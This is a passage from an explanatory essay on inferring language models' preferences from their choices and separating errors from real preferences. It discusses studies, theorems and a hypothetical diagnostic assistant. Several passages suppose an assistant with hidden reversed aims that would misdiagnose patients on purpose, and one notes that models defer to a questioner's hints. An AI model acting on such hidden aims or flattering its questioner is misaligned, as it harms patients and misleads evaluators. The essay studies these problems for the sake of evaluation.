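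Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, count flat responses as evidence against a model's having coherent preferences. They told eight models to maximise their points in a game with six versions. In five versions, the highest-scoring move had a consequence such as shutdown or the loss of computing power, with a severity from 0 to 10. In the sixth, a lower-scoring move earned free time. They found no detectable trade-off in 26 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence. But a model that cares only about points, as the prompt told it to, would also choose the same move at every severity. A flat response should count as neither a pass nor a failure unless the evaluator has reason to expect a change within the tested range.

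Ajayi and colleagues recognise that their main test is strict, so they add two other measures. The first is the trend test, which showed a significant rise in 77.2% of curves on average. The second, *isotonic R²*, measures how closely a curve matches the nearest one that moves in only one direction. It averaged 0.932, where 1 is a perfect match, while seven unrelated random numbers would average at most 0.53. The curve in the table with one small dip scores about 0.997. But a falling curve can score as high as a rising one, so a model that consistently preferred worse outcomes would also score well.

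They also tested whether a ladder's steps help predict new choices. For each ladder, they fitted a formula to 80% of the pairs of steps and outside statements, allowing for some statements being harder to beat, and used it to predict the choices in the remaining 20%. The formula gave a higher probability to a choice in favour of the ladder than to one against it in 91.8% of comparisons, averaged across ladders and models. When they shuffled the step labels, the figure fell to 66.4%. About 95% of the ladders passed this test after a correction for running many tests.

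This answers the objection that the steps mean nothing to the models. It doesn't show that the dips are real, because the formula assumes a steady trend and can predict well whether or not a dip would recur. The study gives good evidence that models respond to improvements in an outcome, and weaker evidence about how often they contradict themselves. An evaluator could get a clearer answer by choosing outside statements that the model finds about as attractive as the middle step, so that flat curves are rarer, and by counting only dips that recur with new wording.

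### Prices that should agree

With prices, the evaluator can predict the size of a change as well as its direction. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a short description of a user's priorities and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. The models had to state either the most the user would pay for an item or how much the price of one offer would have to change for the user to find it exactly as attractive as another.

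Suppose a model reports that a traveller would pay up to $250 for an eight-hour flight and up to $400 for a five-hour one. The airline sells the slow flight for $220 and the fast one for $300. The slow flight is then worth $30 more than it costs, and the fast one $100 more, so the fast flight should be able to cost another $70 before the traveller is indifferent. In general, if the user would pay at most *Vₓ* and *Vᵧ* for two items with listed prices *p* and *q*, the second price should have to rise by

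$$(V_y - q) - (V_x - p)$$

If the model's answer is instead that the fast flight could cost only $40 more, its answers differ by $30, or about 12% of the average listed price. If the answer is that the fast flight would have to become cheaper, the two methods lead to different recommendations.

The other check uses only questions about pairs of offers. Suppose there is also a flight of six and a half hours for $260. In the model's answers, this middle flight could cost $30 more before the traveller would be indifferent between it and the slow one, and the fast flight could cost $25 more before the traveller would be indifferent between it and the middle one. The answer for the fast flight against the slow one should therefore be $55. The model's direct answer of $40 is $15 less than that, a gap of about 6% of the average price of the slow and fast flights.

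The values come from the model, and the evaluator assumes that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price, which economists call *quasi-linearity*. Ford and colleagues asked every question 15 times in separate conversations and compared averages, so that random variation wouldn't count as a contradiction. They also searched for the set of item values that best fitted all the answers. The first three columns of figures show the typical error that remained, as a percentage of the average price, and the last two show how often each check found a statistically significant disagreement.

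| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Direct answer against sum of steps | Pair answer against item values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 69% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 39% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 40% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55% | 88% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6% | 42% |

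Qwen has the fewest significant disagreements but the largest error on hotels. Its answers seem to vary more between runs, which makes disagreements harder to establish. An evaluator who compared only the counts would wrongly conclude that Qwen was the most consistent.

The hotel figures need some caution too. The hotels had 0.5, 2.8 or 5 stars and cost $100, $550 or $1,000 a night, so some questions were about a half-star room for $1,000. For each described user, the fit could also adjust only 3 values to match 23 averages for hotels, compared with 19 values to match 38 averages for flights. The small errors for flights and apartments therefore partly reflect the flexibility of the fit.

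In most comparisons, the disagreement changed the estimated size of a preference but not which offer the user should choose. The pair answers and the item values clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. Small errors could also build up. When the researchers divided a comparison into 16 steps instead of two, GPT-OSS 120B's average disagreement rose from 8% to 36% of the price, though they tried this on only four comparisons.

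Some disagreements could be reasonable. Suppose a renter can spend at most $2,500 a month. She might pay all of it for either of two apartments, although she much prefers the larger one. The item values would be equal, but if both apartments cost $1,500, she might pay another $300 for the larger one. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that quasi-linearity excludes tight budgets like hers.

The models were also judging a described user's preferences, not their own, so the results provide little evidence about whether the models themselves have stable preferences. They do suggest that a developer shouldn't treat different kinds of price questions as interchangeable when a model stands in for a customer. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether real users would have been more consistent.

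*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports an experiment in which four models chose which of two gambles they themselves preferred. One gamble might offer an 80% chance of $10, and the other a 20% chance of $40. In separate conversations, the models set a selling price for each gamble. Their choices and prices disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. In the most common disagreement, a model chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern that the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in people in the 1970s. Disagreement was rare when one gamble was better in every respect, so a general inability to compare gambles doesn't explain the result.

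The hospital could run a similar check on its diagnostic assistant without assuming anything about money. It could ask, in separate conversations, how many false alarms are as bad as one missed illness, how many deferrals are as bad as one false alarm, and how many deferrals are as bad as one missed illness. With the hospital's own costs, the answers would be 4, 2 and 8. The assistant may give other numbers, but to be consistent, the third must equal the product of the first two. If it answers 4, 2 and 20, no single list of costs fits all three answers.

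## Telling mistakes from unusual preferences

When a decision doesn't fit the standard inferred from the assistant, either the assistant made a mistake or the evaluator inferred the wrong standard. The evaluator faces the same problem when the assistant's answers contradict each other, and has to decide which one was the mistake.

Suppose the diagnostic assistant may answer only "ill" or "not ill". Like the hospital, it counts a missed illness as 4 and a false alarm as 1, and it follows the softmax rule with noise of 0.5. But it also leans towards whichever answer the prompt lists first, which adds 1 to the log-odds of that answer. If the prompt lists "ill" first and the chance of illness is *p*, then

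$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{ill})}{\Pr(\text{not ill})} = \frac{4p-(1-p)}{0.5} + 1 = 10p - 1$$

An evaluator who hasn't thought of the lean will fit only costs and noise. A missed-illness cost of 9 with noise of 1 also gives 10*p* − 1, so the fit is exact, and data from more patients would never expose the problem. The evaluator would report that the assistant assigns missed illnesses more than twice the cost the hospital does, when the assistant actually shares the hospital's values and the lean is a mistake.

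Listing "not ill" first changes the log-odds to 10*p* − 3, which fits an assistant that treats a missed illness as about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. An evaluator who has seen both orders can conclude either that the assistant's values change with the order of the answers, or that its values are constant and the order biases its choices. Nearly everyone would conclude that it has a bias. But that conclusion depends on judging that the order of the answers isn't worth caring about, and the assistant's record doesn't contain that judgement.

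### Opposite aims, identical behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general. They were concerned with machines that learn what people want, but their argument applies to any agent. They divide an agent into a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a *policy*, meaning what the agent does in every possible situation. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and blunders.

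Suppose the assistant says "ill" for a patient with a 60% chance of illness and "not ill" for one with a 5% chance. At the hospital's costs, both answers are the best available. At least three explanations fit:

| What the assistant wants | How it chooses | Patient at 60% | Patient at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low costs for the hospital | Takes the action that serves this aim best | "Ill" | "Not ill" |
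| High costs for the hospital | Takes the action that serves this aim worst | "Ill" | "Not ill" |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule | "Ill" | "Not ill" |

For every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(*R*) = π. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Observing the policy therefore rules out no reward function unless the observer already knows something about the planner.

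The explanations in the table predict different behaviour when something changes. If a developer retrained the assistant to pursue its aims more effectively, it would stay useful if it wanted low costs, but it would start misdiagnosing people on purpose if it wanted high costs. The assistant's behaviour so far is no evidence against the second explanation, even though it sounds absurd.

An observer who has to act on a guess about the reward function can also do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the observer does, some reward function consistent with the behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

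### More data and simpler explanations

More data can resolve a milder ambiguity. If an agent always chooses optimally, several reward functions may explain its behaviour in one setting, and watching it in other settings can separate them. But Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so the observer could predict every further decision and would learn nothing from watching it.

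*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related result about records of past behaviour. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same records but call for different actions. A procedure that uses only those records behaves the same way in both worlds, so its chances of being right in each add up to at most 1, and it must be wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. The paper notes that experiments, reliable declarations of preference or justified limits on the possible worlds can settle which action is right.

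An experiment helps less against Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which assumes an observer who already knows how the agent would behave in the experiment. A declaration helps only if the evaluator has reason to trust it, and a limit on the possible worlds needs justification.

A scientist with several theories that fit the data would usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Given any explanation of an agent's behaviour, a few extra lines of code can run it to get the agent's policy, then add that the agent wants nothing and just follows that policy. This empty explanation is therefore almost as short as the shortest one possible, and so is one that rewards the agent for doing exactly what it does. Reversing both the agent's aim and how it chooses actions also takes only a few symbols,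 so simplicity can't distinguish an agent that wants patients to recover from one that wants them to die and always chooses badly. Accounting for how long the programs take to run doesn't solve this.

They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the empty one. It would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay, and why the shift seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is weaker, and they state its conclusion as a conjecture. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour if the behaviour arises that way. The problem of reversed aims remains even if they are wrong about this.

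Evidence about how an agent reaches its decisions can help when its behaviour alone doesn't distinguish a mistake from an unusual preference. In an example from their appendix, Alice holds a full house at poker and calls against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is stronger. Reading the steps of her reasoning would show which explanation is right, if the reader knew which step represents the cards and which represents Bob's confidence. An evaluator of a language model faces the same difficulty when interpreting the model's internal activity. Asking Alice how likely she is to win would also help, but only if she answers honestly.

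### Assumptions that observation can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences from behaviour requires *normative assumptions* about which reward functions are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. An observer can't derive these assumptions from observations alone. People make them constantly. For example, if someone says "I shouldn't have done that", we usually take the regret as evidence about what they wanted.

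*Normative assumptions*, a later post on the same problem, shows how much these judgements depend on context. In experiments on *anchoring*, people who have just heard a high but irrelevant number offer more for a product than people who have heard a low one. Almost everyone calls this a bias. It is less clearly a bias if the seller compliments some buyers and insults others, and the complimented ones offer more. If the seller also broadcasts the exchange publicly, paying less after an insult looks reasonable. The pattern of offers could be the same in all three cases, but we judge them differently because we assume that people care about public humiliation and don't care about random numbers. The post concludes that rationality is "mainly a theory about what doesn't matter".

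The hospital made such a judgement when it decided which details of a case may affect how serious an error is. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such judgements vary between cultures, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions.

Philosophers had faced a similar problem when they asked how anyone could interpret a speaker of a completely unknown language. Donald Davidson argued in the 1970s that an interpreter can't tell what the speaker's words mean without knowing what the speaker believes, or find out the beliefs without understanding the words. His solution, the *principle of charity*, was to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world, by the interpreter's own standards. David Lewis, who asked how the physical facts about a person could determine that person's beliefs and desires, added that these should be reasonable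 for someone who has lived that person's life.

The best argument for charity is that an agent can be mistaken only if it also gets enough right. A doctor can be wrong about malaria only if enough of the doctor's other beliefs are true for the mistaken one to be about malaria. On this view, we must assume that an agent is mostly rational to attribute beliefs and aims to it at all.

Charity rules out the interpretation that the assistant wants high costs and always fails to cause them. But it is risky in an evaluation meant to find bad aims. Lewis's version also favours desires that seem reasonable, so it could lead an evaluator to explain those aims away. It is also hard to say what a model trained to predict text could reasonably want. An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by being charitable about the model's competence but not its values. Even then, the evaluator has assumed that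 the model is mostly rational, so they can't report that as a finding, though they can report particular errors.

### True preferences behind flawed choices

Economists have traditionally judged whether a policy makes people better off by whether it gives them what they prefer, and inferred those preferences from their choices. This stops working when choices change with irrelevant features of the context, so economists need a way to separate mistakes from preferences. A common approach is to treat such changes as mistakes and reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) criticises this approach. An evaluator who averages a model's choices over both orders of the options is using a simple version of the same approach.

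The case for purification is that some choices are plainly mistakes. A traveller who misreads a timetable and boards the wrong train hasn't revealed a preference for the wrong destination. If a standard had to treat every choice as a true preference, it couldn't be used to help anyone choose better.

Infante and colleagues object that purification implicitly treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Suppose a diner chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. The diner may have made no reasoning error either time, in which case correcting errors would leave two conflicting choices and no true preference. The objection seems at least as strong for language models. The example of the biased assistant stipulated separate numbers for the costs and the lean, but a real network may not separate them.

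*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It relies on *structural* rationality, which concerns whether an agent's attitudes fit together, instead of *procedural* rationality, which concerns how the agent reasons. The purified preferences can then be a coherent set that the economist constructs from the choices. An evaluator could use such a set as a standard for a model, but would have less reason to expect it to predict new behaviour, since nothing in the model has to correspond to it. Coherence alone also can't determine whether the biased assistant's missed-illness cost should be 4, 9 or 2.3.

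In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to do without hidden preferences. By their definition, an agent unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if it never chooses *y* when *x* is available. Under weak assumptions, this relation has no cycles, even if the agent's choices are inconsistent. The best argument for the approach, given in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, is that it respects people's choices without relying on possibly unverifiable claims about their underlying objectives.

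Suppose the assistant sees the same record, with a 30% chance of illness, in several wordings. It defers in some and says "ill" in others, but never says "not ill". By this criterion, deferring and "ill" both rank above "not ill", and neither ranks above the other. This ranking is cautious and plausible, but a language model that occasionally answers at random will eventually choose every option, and then the criterion can't rank any of them. The evaluator would have to replace "never" with a threshold such as "less than 2% of the time", which is again an assumption about error. The criterion also doesn't overrule choices, so an assistant that dismissed sick patients in every wording would count as preferring to dismiss them.

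### Estimating the errors along with the preferences

An evaluator can instead assume that errors take a particular form and estimate their size together with the preferences. But even the softmax rule, which some use to describe mistakes, has another interpretation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that an agent that maximises expected reward nearly always has one best action, so its choices shouldn't look random. Economists in this field say the choices look random because the agent sees things the observer doesn't. On that interpretation, a surprising deferral is a good decision made for a reason the observer can't see.

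Assumptions of this sort can be useful in practice. Rawat and Rust describe how researchers estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. But what an observer assumes about errors also determines how much it can learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average loss shrinks towards zero, it can identify the preferred action in each situation but can learn nothing general about how the other actions compare. If the agent follows the softmax rule, the observer can infer how much worse each inferior action is from how often the agent chooses it, and can estimate the whole reward function. But the softmax rule is a strong assumption, because an agent must know the value of every action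 to follow it exactly.

Abels and colleagues, in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, allow for five departures from perfect choice:

- *Precision* is the inverse of the softmax noise.
- *Discounting* gives later consequences less weight.
- *Short planning* is the probability that the model considers only the current round.
- *Repetition* is a tendency to repeat the previous action, or to avoid it.
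- *Lapses* are choices made entirely at random.

The probability of action *a* is then

$$\Pr(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\bigl[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a)+\omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a)\bigr]+\frac{\varepsilon}{n}$$

where ε is the lapse rate, ω is the probability of short planning and *n* is the number of actions. The two terms in square brackets are softmax probabilities, based on all remaining rounds and on the current round alone. Precision and repetition affect both of them, and discounting affects only the one with the longer horizon. The preferences are four weights, for the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between the two and an environmental outcome.

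The researchers had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three games of up to five rounds, with 500 scenarios per game. Each player received 10 tokens a round, and the prompt stated the rule the partner would follow. In the public goods game, contributing leaves the contributor with less but benefits the other player. In the collective-risk game, contributing too little risks a loss for both players. In the common-pool game, the players draw on a shared stock that can collapse.

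A two-round public goods game shows how varied decisions can separate error from preference. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.6 to that player and 0.9 to the partner. Suppose also that the partner will copy the model's first contribution in the second round. For each token it contributes in the first round, the model loses 0.4 now and gains 0.9 later, so even a selfish model should contribute if it gives the future a weight above 0.44. In the second round, the model should contribute only if it puts more than about 31% of its weight on the partner's payoff. A model that contributes only in the first round looks selfish and far-sighted, one that never contributes looks selfish and short-sighted, and one that contributes in both appears to care about its partner.

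These inferences depend on the assumed form of error. Precision can't be negative, so the formula excludes an agent that pursues the opposite of its aims. As in charitable interpretation, the estimation also uses prior probabilities that favour accurate, far-sighted choice, and attributes behaviour to error only when the data support it. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that estimating preferences and decision-making jointly doesn't establish a unique division between them.

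The estimates did predict new scenarios well. To vary the models' preferences, the researchers wrote 24 personas, such as one that cares only about its own payoff, and 23 of them had definite target weights. The full formula predicted held-out choices better than a perfect planner with the target weights. It also predicted them better than a version that kept the target weights but re-estimated all five error terms, so at least some of the departures from the instructions were systematic.

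Estimating preferences without the error terms also gave worse predictions. But that comparison assumed that the AI model almost always chooses the option it prefers, which is false for any model with noisy answers. None of the four main comparisons combined estimated preferences with softmax noise alone, so they don't show how much the planning, repetition and lapse terms add to that simpler formula.

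When Abels and colleagues transferred the estimates from one game to another without refitting, the most probable action under those estimates usually matched the model's choice at least as often as the perfect planner's action did. Estimates from the collective-risk game transferred best. The researchers transferred the error terms along with the preferences, so this doesn't show that the preferences alone would have been enough. However, the personas' preference estimates also correlated across games, nearly as strongly as they correlated with the target weights and sometimes more strongly.

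Estimates from standard preference questionnaires did less well. The 15 questionnaires, mostly adapted from research on people, asked models, for example, to divide tokens with a passive recipient or give some up to retire emission permits. Without a persona, all three models appeared to value the recipient's payoff about as much as their own. In the games, they appeared to give their partner's payoff almost no weight. Short-sightedness can't explain the difference, because it remained in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for.

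Neither set of answers is necessarily mistaken. The models may have treated the instruments as questions about fairness and the games as contests to win, so each set could reflect a different goal. Some of the difference could also come from the prompts, because each game and persona had only one wording.

### Planting preferences and trying to recover them

An evaluator who knows an agent's preferences can check whether the method finds them. The personas provide a partial test. Across the games, the estimates correlated with the targets at 0.87 to 0.92 and clearly separated selfish personas from altruistic ones. They were much less exact for intermediate weights. Personas with target weights of 1/3 and 1/2 on payoffs received average estimates of 0.47 and 0.48.

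When a persona cared only about the environment, its environmental weight should have been estimated at 1. The average estimate was 0.99 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the common-pool game. The method may have failed in the common-pool game, perhaps because taking less from the stock can both protect it and raise the player's own earnings. Alternatively, the models may not have followed the persona. Knowing the instruction doesn't rule this out, because it specifies only the preferences the model was supposed to have.

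Buchanan and Foster came closer when they trained known risk preferences into a model and recovered them from new choices. But testing whether a method can separate mistakes from preferences requires a model with known mistakes as well as known preferences. The biased assistant would work well because a few lines of code can simulate it. A method passes if it recovers the assistant's missed-illness penalty of 4 and lean of 1, and fails if it instead returns a penalty of 9 and no lean. If "ill" always came first, predictions on held-out patients wouldn't reveal the failure, because both answers imply the same choices.

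Abels and colleagues could use simulated players in the same way. If the method recovered a weight of 1 from simulated players in the common-pool game, the estimate of 0.42 would be stronger evidence of how the language models responded to the persona. But the simulation would only include errors that somebody had thought of, so its success couldn't show that a real model's errors take the same form.

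### Asking the model which choice it stands by

Perhaps the simplest remedy is to show the assistant its two conflicting decisions and ask which one it endorses. People reconsider their own decisions when they notice a contradiction, and their second thoughts often deserve more weight than their first. If the assistant says it should have deferred both times, the evaluator can record the decision in which it didn't defer as a mistake.

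But the endorsement is also an output of the assistant, so whatever distorted its decisions may distort the endorsement too. *Normative assumptions* makes the same point about people. If we don't trust what people say about their values, we might ask them which of those statements are true, but their answers will have biases too. Treating these answers as authoritative is itself a normative assumption, though often a sensible one.

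The second answer can also depend on how the questioner argues. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the independence axiom. People disagreed about which answers were rational, and when the researchers argued for one side, some participants reversed their earlier judgement. Language models often defer to the person they are talking to, so an evaluator who hints at the expected answer may get that answer because of the hint.

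The evaluator can reduce this problem by showing the assistant the two decisions in both orders, in new conversations, and by arguing for each in turn. If the assistant endorses the same decision every time, that is better evidence than a single reply. It may still only prefer cautious-sounding answers, so the evaluator should also check whether the endorsement predicts its other decisions. For example, if the assistant endorses deferral whenever two wordings conflict, it should tend to defer when it sees similar records in a third wording. A person who recognises a mistake may avoid it next time, but a language model usually won't remember the conversation. Even if the assistant sincerely disowns a decision, it can therefore make the same one for the next patient.

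### How goal-directed is the behaviour?

Before calling a decision a mistake, an evaluator might ask whether the supposed aim explains the model's behaviour at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. For a single decision among *n* actions with a known utility function *U*, the measure is

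$$\text{MEG}_U = \max_{k}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_k(a) - \log\frac{1}{n}\right], \qquad \pi_k(a) \propto e^{k\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a]}$$

*Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) measures how much better the softmax rule π*ₖ* predicts the system's actions than random guessing does, using the value of *k* that gives the highest score. The softmax rule is the most random way to behave while achieving a given average utility, and *k* is the inverse of the noise.

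In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and cheese lies on one side. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 otherwise. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best value of *k* is about 0.69, which predicts exactly that rate. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, and the score is the difference between them, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and one that moves at random scores 0.

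A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure allows *k* to be negative. The rule then favours the actions with the lowest utility and predicts this mouse perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues think this result is reasonable because the score measures how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident. Avoiding the cheese every time takes as much information about its location as finding it every time.

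One variant of the measure gives a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance. This would separate the two mice by assuming that a system which reliably gets less cheese than a random one isn't pursuing cheese. The assumption is natural, but it is another form of charity, since it rules out a mouse that wants cheese and always chooses wrongly. The original measure shows that the cheese's location affects what the mouse does, but not whether the mouse wants the cheese.

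The score also depends on which outcomes the evaluator includes. If utility can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model's text this way would not be very informative. They tested the measure only in small grid worlds, and to use it, an evaluator must be able to run different policies in the environment.

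For the hospital, a high score in the wrong direction would be a useful warning. An assistant that gives the wrong diagnosis for every patient must be able to identify the right one. It may prefer to misdiagnose patients, or it may have reversed the codes in a prompt that used 1 for "ill" and 0 for "not ill". The hospital can test this by letting it answer in words. If the diagnoses are then correct, the codes are the likely cause, assuming that an assistant that preferred to misdiagnose patients would also do so in words.

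## Adding a standard from outside the model

An assistant can decide perfectly by its own standard and still do a great deal of harm. Suppose the diagnostic assistant has accurate probabilities and always takes the action with the lowest expected cost, but assigns a cost of 0.01 to a missed illness, 0.5 to a deferral and 1 to a false alarm. It will say "not ill" for every patient whose chance of illness is 99% or less. An evaluator who looked only for contradictions would find none, because no bettor could make a Dutch book against the assistant, its fitted costs would predict its decisions about new patients, and extra symptoms would never make it less likely to say "ill".

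Making this assistant more consistent would make it worse. With noise of 0.1, it would diagnose illness in about 29% of patients with a 90% chance of being ill, but only by accident, and removing the noise would remove those correct diagnoses. The hospital therefore needs a standard that doesn't come from the assistant, and it already has one in its own list of costs.

### Supplying the costs

If the prompt states the hospital's costs, the evaluator no longer has to infer what the assistant should be pursuing and can test whether it pursues that. Yamin and colleagues did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They added a list of costs to the prompt for their four diagnostic tasks, fitted costs to the resulting decisions, and measured how far these had moved from the model's default:

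$$\text{movement} = 1 - \frac{\log(c_{\text{after}}/c_{\text{requested}})}{\log(c_{\text{default}}/c_{\text{requested}})}$$

Each *c* is the cost of a missed illness relative to that of a false alarm. Suppose a model treats the two mistakes as equally bad by default and is prompted to treat a missed illness as 4 times as bad as a false alarm. If its fitted cost is then 4, the movement is 1. A fitted cost of 2 gives 0.5, and a fitted cost of 8 gives 1.5. A fitted cost of 0.5 gives −0.5, because the model has moved in the wrong direction.

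The fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount. Those of GPT-5 with high reasoning came within 20% of the full movement more often than the other models' did, though they moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's costs moved the wrong way in 25% of settings and were the most likely to move too little. Llama 4 Scout's costs were the most likely to move too far, and DeepSeek-R1's were the most likely to move the wrong way.

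The fitted cost of a missed illness moved in the wrong direction more often than the fitted cost of a deferral. The prompt's sample answer, which again changed from "Can decide: No" to "Can decide: Yes", may have helped move the deferral cost in the right direction. If a model deferred on almost everyone by default, anything that made it defer less would have moved its fitted deferral cost towards the requested one, whether or not it had used the list.

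Yamin and colleagues also checked whether they could predict how much a model would improve. They used the requested costs and the patients' true conditions to score its decisions before and after the change. They then simulated an agent that used the model's reported probabilities and switched from the default costs to the requested ones. The simulated improvement correlated with the real one at 0.56. When the simulated agent switched instead to the costs the model had actually adopted, the correlation rose to 0.91. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the first prediction was inaccurate mainly because the models only partly adopted the requested costs.

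That is plausible, but only the 0.56 comes from a forecast. To get the 0.91, the researchers fitted costs to the new decisions, then used those costs to predict the loss from the same decisions. An evaluator who wants to know in advance whether stating the costs will help can't do this.

Supplying better probabilities had less predictable effects. When the prompt gave the frequency of illness among similar patients, predictions based on an agent with the better probabilities and unchanged costs correlated negatively with the actual improvement (−0.26). Letting the costs change too raised the correlation to 0.75. Yamin and colleagues infer that the extra information changed the models' effective preferences.

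Measurement error could produce the same pattern. The assistant described earlier weighs mistakes as the hospital does but reports half the probability it acts on, and its fitted missed-illness cost is 12. If the prompt supplies an accurate probability and the evaluator uses it for the fit, the cost falls to 4. The assistant's preferences seem to have changed, although only the measurement has. Refitting the costs would improve the prediction under either explanation, so we can't tell from the 0.75 which one is correct.

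Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, tested a wider range of requests on 1,248 descriptions of patients who might need emergency care. They told models to treat a missed emergency as anywhere from a tenth as bad as an unnecessary referral to 100 times as bad. GPT and DeepSeek models followed these requests closely over most of the range when they reasoned first. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning, but GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted unless they reasoned first. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction but too little.

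Stating the threshold directly gave similar results, so converting costs into a threshold doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. A weak response isn't always a fault, because a hospital might want an assistant that resists treating a missed emergency as a minor inconvenience. But if the assistant also resists the request for extra caution, the hospital can't rely on the prompt to set the assistant's priorities.

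### Training a model to use the costs

Prompting often isn't enough for small models, which a hospital may need if patient data can't leave its computers. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, trained six of them, from the Gemma and Qwen families, to apply supplied costs. One case concerns a student who may drop out. Supporting a student who would have stayed anyway costs 100, and failing to support one who drops out costs 1,000. The best policy is to offer support when

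$$p \ge \frac{100}{100 + 1000} \approx 9.1\%$$

The researchers built 200 such cases from 20 datasets and described the same stakes in eight ways, for example as an insurance decision or a bet. They asked each model for a probability before mentioning any stakes, then for a probability and a decision together. This distinguishes a model that changes its belief when the stakes change from one that keeps its belief and acts against it.

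When the untrained models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same response. Mentioning the costs also shifted their reported probabilities by about 16 to 24 percentage points beyond sampling noise. Some of the larger models had error rates of only 5% to 8% when the prompt asked them to reason first.

The researchers trained each model on its own earlier probabilities, each paired with the best action at that probability. Errors fell for all six models, including on subjects left out of the training. New descriptions of the costs were harder for the models. When training had included no description of a similar kind, models that answered directly still got 16% to 43% of decisions wrong. Three of the models trained to reason first did worse on such descriptions than they had before training. They had probably learned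 some of the training formats along with the rule.

The second part of the study removed a cost from the prompt. In the student's case, the prompt gave the length of the intervention, about 45 minutes, instead of the cost of unnecessary support. Without that cost there is no threshold to apply, so the correct response is to give a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision. When untrained models answered directly, they correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Always answering that nothing was missing would have scored 50%. After training, the models scored between 85% and 99.7%.

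However, when no costs were missing, models trained to spot missing costs made worse decisions than models trained only to decide. Yamin and colleagues therefore used one model to check for missing costs and passed the complete cases to another. This combination gave fully correct responses in 88% to 99% of cases for five of the six models.

Instead of only refusing, the assistant can often tell the user which value judgement the decision depends on, without making it for them. For example, if the student has a 60% chance of dropping out, support is the better choice as long as unnecessary support costs less than 1,500.

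None of this training makes the probabilities accurate. A model might give a group of students a 5% chance of dropping out when half of them will leave. Given that estimate, it should withhold support at these costs, and it would score perfectly for doing so. Yamin and colleagues say that their measures establish coherence, not accuracy.

### Scoring decisions by what happened

Real outcomes would show that this model's students keep leaving. But a large loss doesn't by itself show whether wrong beliefs or wrong values caused it. An evaluator can find out by replacing either the beliefs or the values, recalculating the decisions, and scoring them with the hospital's costs.

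In this example, an assistant gives a missed illness a weight of only 0.5 and also gets some probabilities wrong. It assesses three groups of 100 patients. The last four columns show the total loss using the hospital's weights of 4 for a missed illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a deferral.

| Patients who are ill | Assistant's probability | Loss now | With accurate probabilities | With the hospital's costs | With both |
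|---|---|---|---|---|---|
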